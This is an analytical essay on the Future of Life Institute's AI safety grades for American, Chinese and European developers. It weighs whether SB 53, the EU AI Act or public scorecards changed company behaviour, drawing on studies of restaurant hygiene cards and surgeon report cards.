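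A further problem with the third claim is that the five American companies face roughly the same laws, yet their scores in Summer 2026 ran from xAI's 0.65 to Anthropic's 2.66. Voluntary rules can't explain a two-point gap between companies that all work under them. Defenders of self-regulation can cite Anthropic as a company that did better without compulsion, while supporters of law can cite xAI as one that a legal minimum would force to improve. A binding minimum would probably improve the lowest-scoring companies most. It would do less about the weakness all the companies share, the lack of a credible plan for controlling very advanced AI, because no legislature knows what an adequate plan would contain.

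### Before and after California's law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, between the last two editions of the Index. Between those editions, the top three companies' scores fell by 0.01 to 0.07, Meta's rose by 0.22, and xAI's fell by 0.52. Someone reading these figures naively would conclude that the law achieved nothing.

Changes in scores between editions are weak evidence of a law's effect. The average score of the seven companies graded in both the Summer and Winter 2025 editions rose by 0.24 between the two, then fell by 0.17 by Summer 2026. A supporter of the EU's AI Act could credit it with the rise, since its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and an opponent of California's SB 53 could blame that law for the fall. But DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, which neither law obviously explains. Changes in the panel and its expectations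 may account for much of that movement.

A somewhat better test uses the Chinese companies as a comparison group, because SB 53 applies most clearly to the American ones. If reviewers had simply become stricter, both groups' scores should have fallen by about the same amount. The five American companies lost 0.08 on average and the three Chinese companies lost 0.30, a difference of 0.22 in the direction we would expect if the law helped. But three companies picked at random from the eight would do at least as badly as the Chinese group about one time in nine. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, none of the Chinese companies had a published safety framework to improve.

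The timing also makes the two editions a poor before-and-after test of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the later edition on 3 June, five months after the law took effect. It says the evidence for the Winter 2025 edition ran to 8 November 2025, after California had enacted the law, so companies that prepared early would already have improved by then.

The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both belong to the current-harms domain, where xAI had an F in each edition. They don't explain the changes in the other five domains, where xAI's average grade fell from 1.06 to 0.54 and Meta's rose from 0.80 to 1.12. Part of both changes may come from disclosure. Meta began answering the institute's survey, and its information-sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell from a C to a D. These two grade changes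 account for roughly half of Meta's gain and a third of xAI's loss, though the survey is only one of the ten indicators in that domain.

The institute could remove one source of doubt with fairly little effort by having the same reviewers grade the evidence from both editions together, without knowing which edition each item came from. Any difference in grades would then reflect the companies' records rather than a change in how strictly the reviewers graded. This still wouldn't show that a law had caused the difference.

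### Mistral and the Chinese companies

Mistral's last place looks like a better argument against binding rules, because Mistral is the leading company from the continent with the strictest AI law. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance."

But the AI Act applies to every company that offers a model in the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sell there and signed the same Code of Practice as Mistral. The Act therefore covers the companies at the top of the table and the one at the bottom, so it can't explain the difference between them. The European Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

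Mistral's grade shows only that a company can work under the EU's duties and sign its Code while publishing almost nothing that outside reviewers consider good safety practice. Mistral may have given the Commission documents that the public never sees, in which case its grade understates its compliance, or it may have done very little. The Summer 2026 edition was the first to include Mistral, so nobody can check whether it was worse before the Act.

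China is a more interesting comparison because its rules bind companies on some subjects and barely cover others. Companies must label AI-made content, file their algorithms and assess the security of services before launching them to the public. Penalties can reach 5% of turnover, compared with 3% for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's Act. Authorities can also suspend a service or remove it from app stores. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how to assess them.

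If binding rules work where they apply, Chinese companies should do relatively well on everyday harms and badly on frontier risk. The table averages the Summer 2026 letter grades, counting each F as zero.

| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |

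The gap between American and Chinese companies nearly disappears in current harms, the domain closest to the subjects that Chinese law covers. This is consistent with law improving grades, but the gap is small partly because xAI's F and Meta's D- pull the American average down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone average 2.23 in this domain.

Differences in disclosure explain the pattern equally well. Much of the evidence on current harms comes from benchmarks that outsiders can run. Evidence on risk assessment and safety frameworks comes mainly from what companies publish, and Chinese companies publish little on either. The institute releases grades only for whole domains, so readers can't separate the two explanations. They would need to compare grades on subjects that outsiders can test and Chinese law covers, such as labels on generated images, with grades on testable subjects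 that the law doesn't cover.

The institute suggests that companies in China may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they expect the government to set the rules. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did sign a set of safety commitments in 2024 from a research body under China's industry ministry. The commitments call for companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". One Index reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

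Reviewers also described full deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. The panel wants binding rules, but it marks down companies that only wait for them. These positions are compatible if the law sets a minimum that companies are supposed to exceed, though a company that expects new rules soon may prefer to wait and see what they require.

### Frameworks written as the deadlines approached

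Companies' safety frameworks show the effect of law more directly than overall scores do, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. For the period between the last two editions of its scorecard, the dates in its grading sheets support this for only three of the five companies.

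| Company | Latest framework in the grading sheets | Frameworks grade, Winter 2025 | Frameworks grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March and April 2026 (two documents) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | C+ | C |
| Meta | April 2026 | D+ | C- |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | August 2025 | D+ | D |

OpenAI's version predates SB 53 and the start of the EU's duties. xAI published its framework in the month those duties began, but months earlier it had promised a revised version under the Seoul commitments, so either the duties or that promise could have been the reason.

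Two of the three companies with new frameworks received higher grades, and one received a lower grade. xAI's grade fell although its document had not changed, so reviewers alone can shift a grade by about a third of a letter. Anthropic's and Meta's gains were barely larger than that. We therefore can't tell from the grades whether the new frameworks are better, and the frameworks' texts are more informative.

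The influence of law is clearest in Anthropic's documents. Alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, the company now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as examples of large-scale harm, close to the figures in SB 53. Anthropic explains that its older policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, rather than the "statutory thresholds". The company probably would not have adopted the figures in its new framework without the law.

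This is partly a change of substance, because Anthropic has now written down how it decides whether the risk of a smaller disaster is acceptable. But the compliance document applies mainly to models that people outside the company use. It covers some internal uses, and Anthropic is still developing a separate process for others. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the company also released the version of its older policy that no longer includes the unconditional promise to pause. The law didn't prevent this, because it requires developers to publish and follow a framework but not to promise a pause.

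Google DeepMind's new version covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the company's own use of its models. This wider coverage is more than disclosure if the company acts on it, but reviewers still couldn't tell who has the authority to stop a release.

Meta's framework now treats loss of control as one of its main risks. It counts an outcome as catastrophic only if the outcome is plausible, the harm is devastating and large-scale, people could not bring it about as described without general-purpose AI, and its effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. The third condition could exclude many risks. If a criminal group can already carry out a cyberattack with ordinary software, a model that made the same attack ten times cheaper might fall outside the framework. One reviewer objected that it "narrows what counts as in-scope risk".

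OpenAI's framework shows a limit of the law's influence. SB 53 had been in force for months when the institute compiled its evidence, but OpenAI had not revised the framework to match it. The framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An accident that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

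Companies thus seem to have supplied what the laws required and little more. Reviewers still found few numerical thresholds and weak independent oversight, and SB 53 requires neither numerical thresholds nor independent audits. This is modest evidence that a stricter law would produce stricter documents. It is weaker evidence of whether companies would follow those documents under pressure.

### Do public grades make self-regulation work?

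A defender of voluntary rules could draw the opposite conclusion from the same scorecards, arguing that companies need publicity more than law because a bad grade embarrasses them into improving. Tegmark's remark to Axios about the survey's influence inside companies fits this view.

The survey is the one case where the Index clearly changed what companies did, since nobody could have answered it if it didn't exist. The institute counted Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's answers as progress in Winter 2025. But answering a questionnaire takes little effort. The recommendations reviewers made in December 2025 are a harder test, because the next edition shows what the companies did about them.

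| Company | Recommendation in Winter 2025 | Reviewers' view in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones | Same recommendation |
| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable; align public positions with safety commitments | Same recommendations |
| Google DeepMind | Make thresholds measurable; clarify who acts when a model crosses one | Same recommendations |
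| Meta | Answer the survey; test more rigorously | Survey answered; more internal and outside tests |
| xAI | Make risk assessment broader and more rigorous | "Gaping holes" remain; survey no longer answered |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy | Neither published |

Only Meta did much of what reviewers had asked, and that may be because its leadership had changed in the meantime. The three Chinese companies had about six months to publish two documents and published neither. No company met the requests that would most limit its freedom, such as those for numerical thresholds.

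Whistleblowing policies are the best example of reputational pressure appearing to work. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic credit for promising to publish its policy, and by the summer of 2026 Anthropic had done so. A public promise to a scorecard, followed by a check half a year later, is how such pressure ought to work. But SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks, took effect in the same period, so Anthropic also had a legal reason to put its policy in order. The published policies offer anonymous channels and cover subjects such as breaches of a safety framework, but they are incomplete. Reviewers gave even the leading companies scores at or near zero for how they investigate reports and check that the system works.

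The Index deserves even less credit for the publication of safety frameworks. Institute staff listed Meta's and xAI's frameworks as progress in Winter 2025, but both companies had promised them at Seoul in May 2024, before the first edition of the Index appeared.

The grades were weakest as a deterrent when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. Reviewers may well have thought that the company's more detailed risk tiers and outside reviews outweighed the lost promise. Still, an executive looking only at the letter grade would have seen no penalty for dropping it.

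### What hygiene grades did for restaurants

Tegmark's comparison with restaurants is useful because economists have studied what happened when a government publicly graded restaurants. Their work gives some idea of when a grade changes behaviour.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county ordered restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection on a card in the window, starting in January 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection results, quarterly revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions across California. Their main sample contained 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998.

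Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Inspectors might have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning, which they estimated fell by 20%.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited this last result in 61% of the debates on restaurant grading that they identified. Nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted such systems since the original study appeared. Ho and his colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions in their own trial near Seattle, but the numbers looked too erratic to detect even a 20% effect, so they went back to the Los Angeles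 evidence.

Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of data on illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the mid-1990s, which investigators traced mainly to contaminated eggs from one ranch. Illness was already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grade cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with about 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced cards that year, it produced an equally large apparent effect.

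In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They conceded that the fall was pronounced only when compared with the central and northern parts of the state, and insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. Ho and his colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the criticism does not affect them. The cards therefore probably changed what customers chose and what inspectors recorded, but the evidence that they prevented illness is now weak.

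The original study used hospital records and data from thousands of restaurants, yet an outbreak caused by contaminated eggs still distorted its results. A comparison of eight AI companies over half a year is far more vulnerable to the same error. The panel changed and a new generation of models came out in that time, and either could have distorted the comparison.

The restaurant cards also had advantages that the Index lacks. Inspectors entered the kitchen without warning, while the Index's reviewers read documents. Customers saw the grade in the window as they chose where to eat. Most importantly, those customers were the people who could get sick. An AI safety grade that shifted 5% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year would be worth $2.5 billion, more than the $1.5 billion that the EU could fine that developer under its rules for general-purpose models. But a business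 that buys access to a model has little reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers. Grades could plausibly influence customers on privacy or harm to children, where the users are the potential victims.

The cards were not a form of self-regulation either. Los Angeles had inspected restaurants for years before it published the results, and every restaurant received a grade whether it wanted one or not. In cities that had not yet adopted the county's rule, restaurants could choose whether to display the card, but inspections were still compulsory. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene in those cities improved almost as much as it did where display was mandatory, though owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon, as it did in most cities within a year.

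### How surgeons improved their grades

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons examining patients could learn things that the databases didn't record. Surgeons could therefore improve their results either by operating better or by turning away patients who were likely to die.

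Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tried to measure both responses. They used records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They measured illness by each patient's hospital costs or days in hospital in the year before treatment.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4% to 5% less ill by these measures than trends in other states would have predicted. To rule out a general improvement in health, Dranove and his colleagues looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, since hospitals can hardly select patients who arrive by ambulance. Those patients had not become healthier. The number of operations rose, but the increase was entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. In an earlier survey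 the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

One benefit of the cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues found higher costs and worse health overall, particularly among the sicker patients, and concluded that the cards did more harm than good in the short run. They did not study whether surgeons improved over a longer period.

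Earlier research in New York had reported dramatic improvements, but it counted only patients who had surgery. An invented example shows why that can mislead. A surgeon operates on 90 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very sick ones, of whom 20% die. The published death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the ten very sick patients, the rate falls to 2%. But if 40% of those ten patients die without the operation, total deaths among the 100 patients rise on average from 3.8 to 5.8.

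An AI company could do the same in several ways. The closest parallel would be to make its chatbot end any conversation with a user who seems suicidal. The company would then face fewer lawsuits and its record on current harms would look better, but a careful reply might have helped some of those users. A company could also avoid tests that might produce alarming results. No company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model that the institute selected. A company that did so and found a large effect would have to report bad news that its rivals had avoided. Or a company could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and submit a less dangerous one to public scrutiny.

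The Index contains no evidence that companies have done these things to improve their grades, and each has innocent explanations. For example, a trial with human volunteers is slow and expensive. Reviewers did suspect something related. One complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said companies did not explain how they choose which risks to test. The same reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise small differences as if they mattered for the largest risks. Leslie raised the same worry about grading in general in a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, suggesting that graded health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal.

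Dranove and his colleagues could detect the selection because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, had records of patients whom surgeons never operated on. The equivalent for AI would be a complete list of the models each company has trained, including those it uses only internally, and of its serious incidents and dangerous-capability tests, whatever the results. The Future of Life Institute can ask for this list in its survey, but four of the nine companies didn't answer the last survey. A regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain the list.
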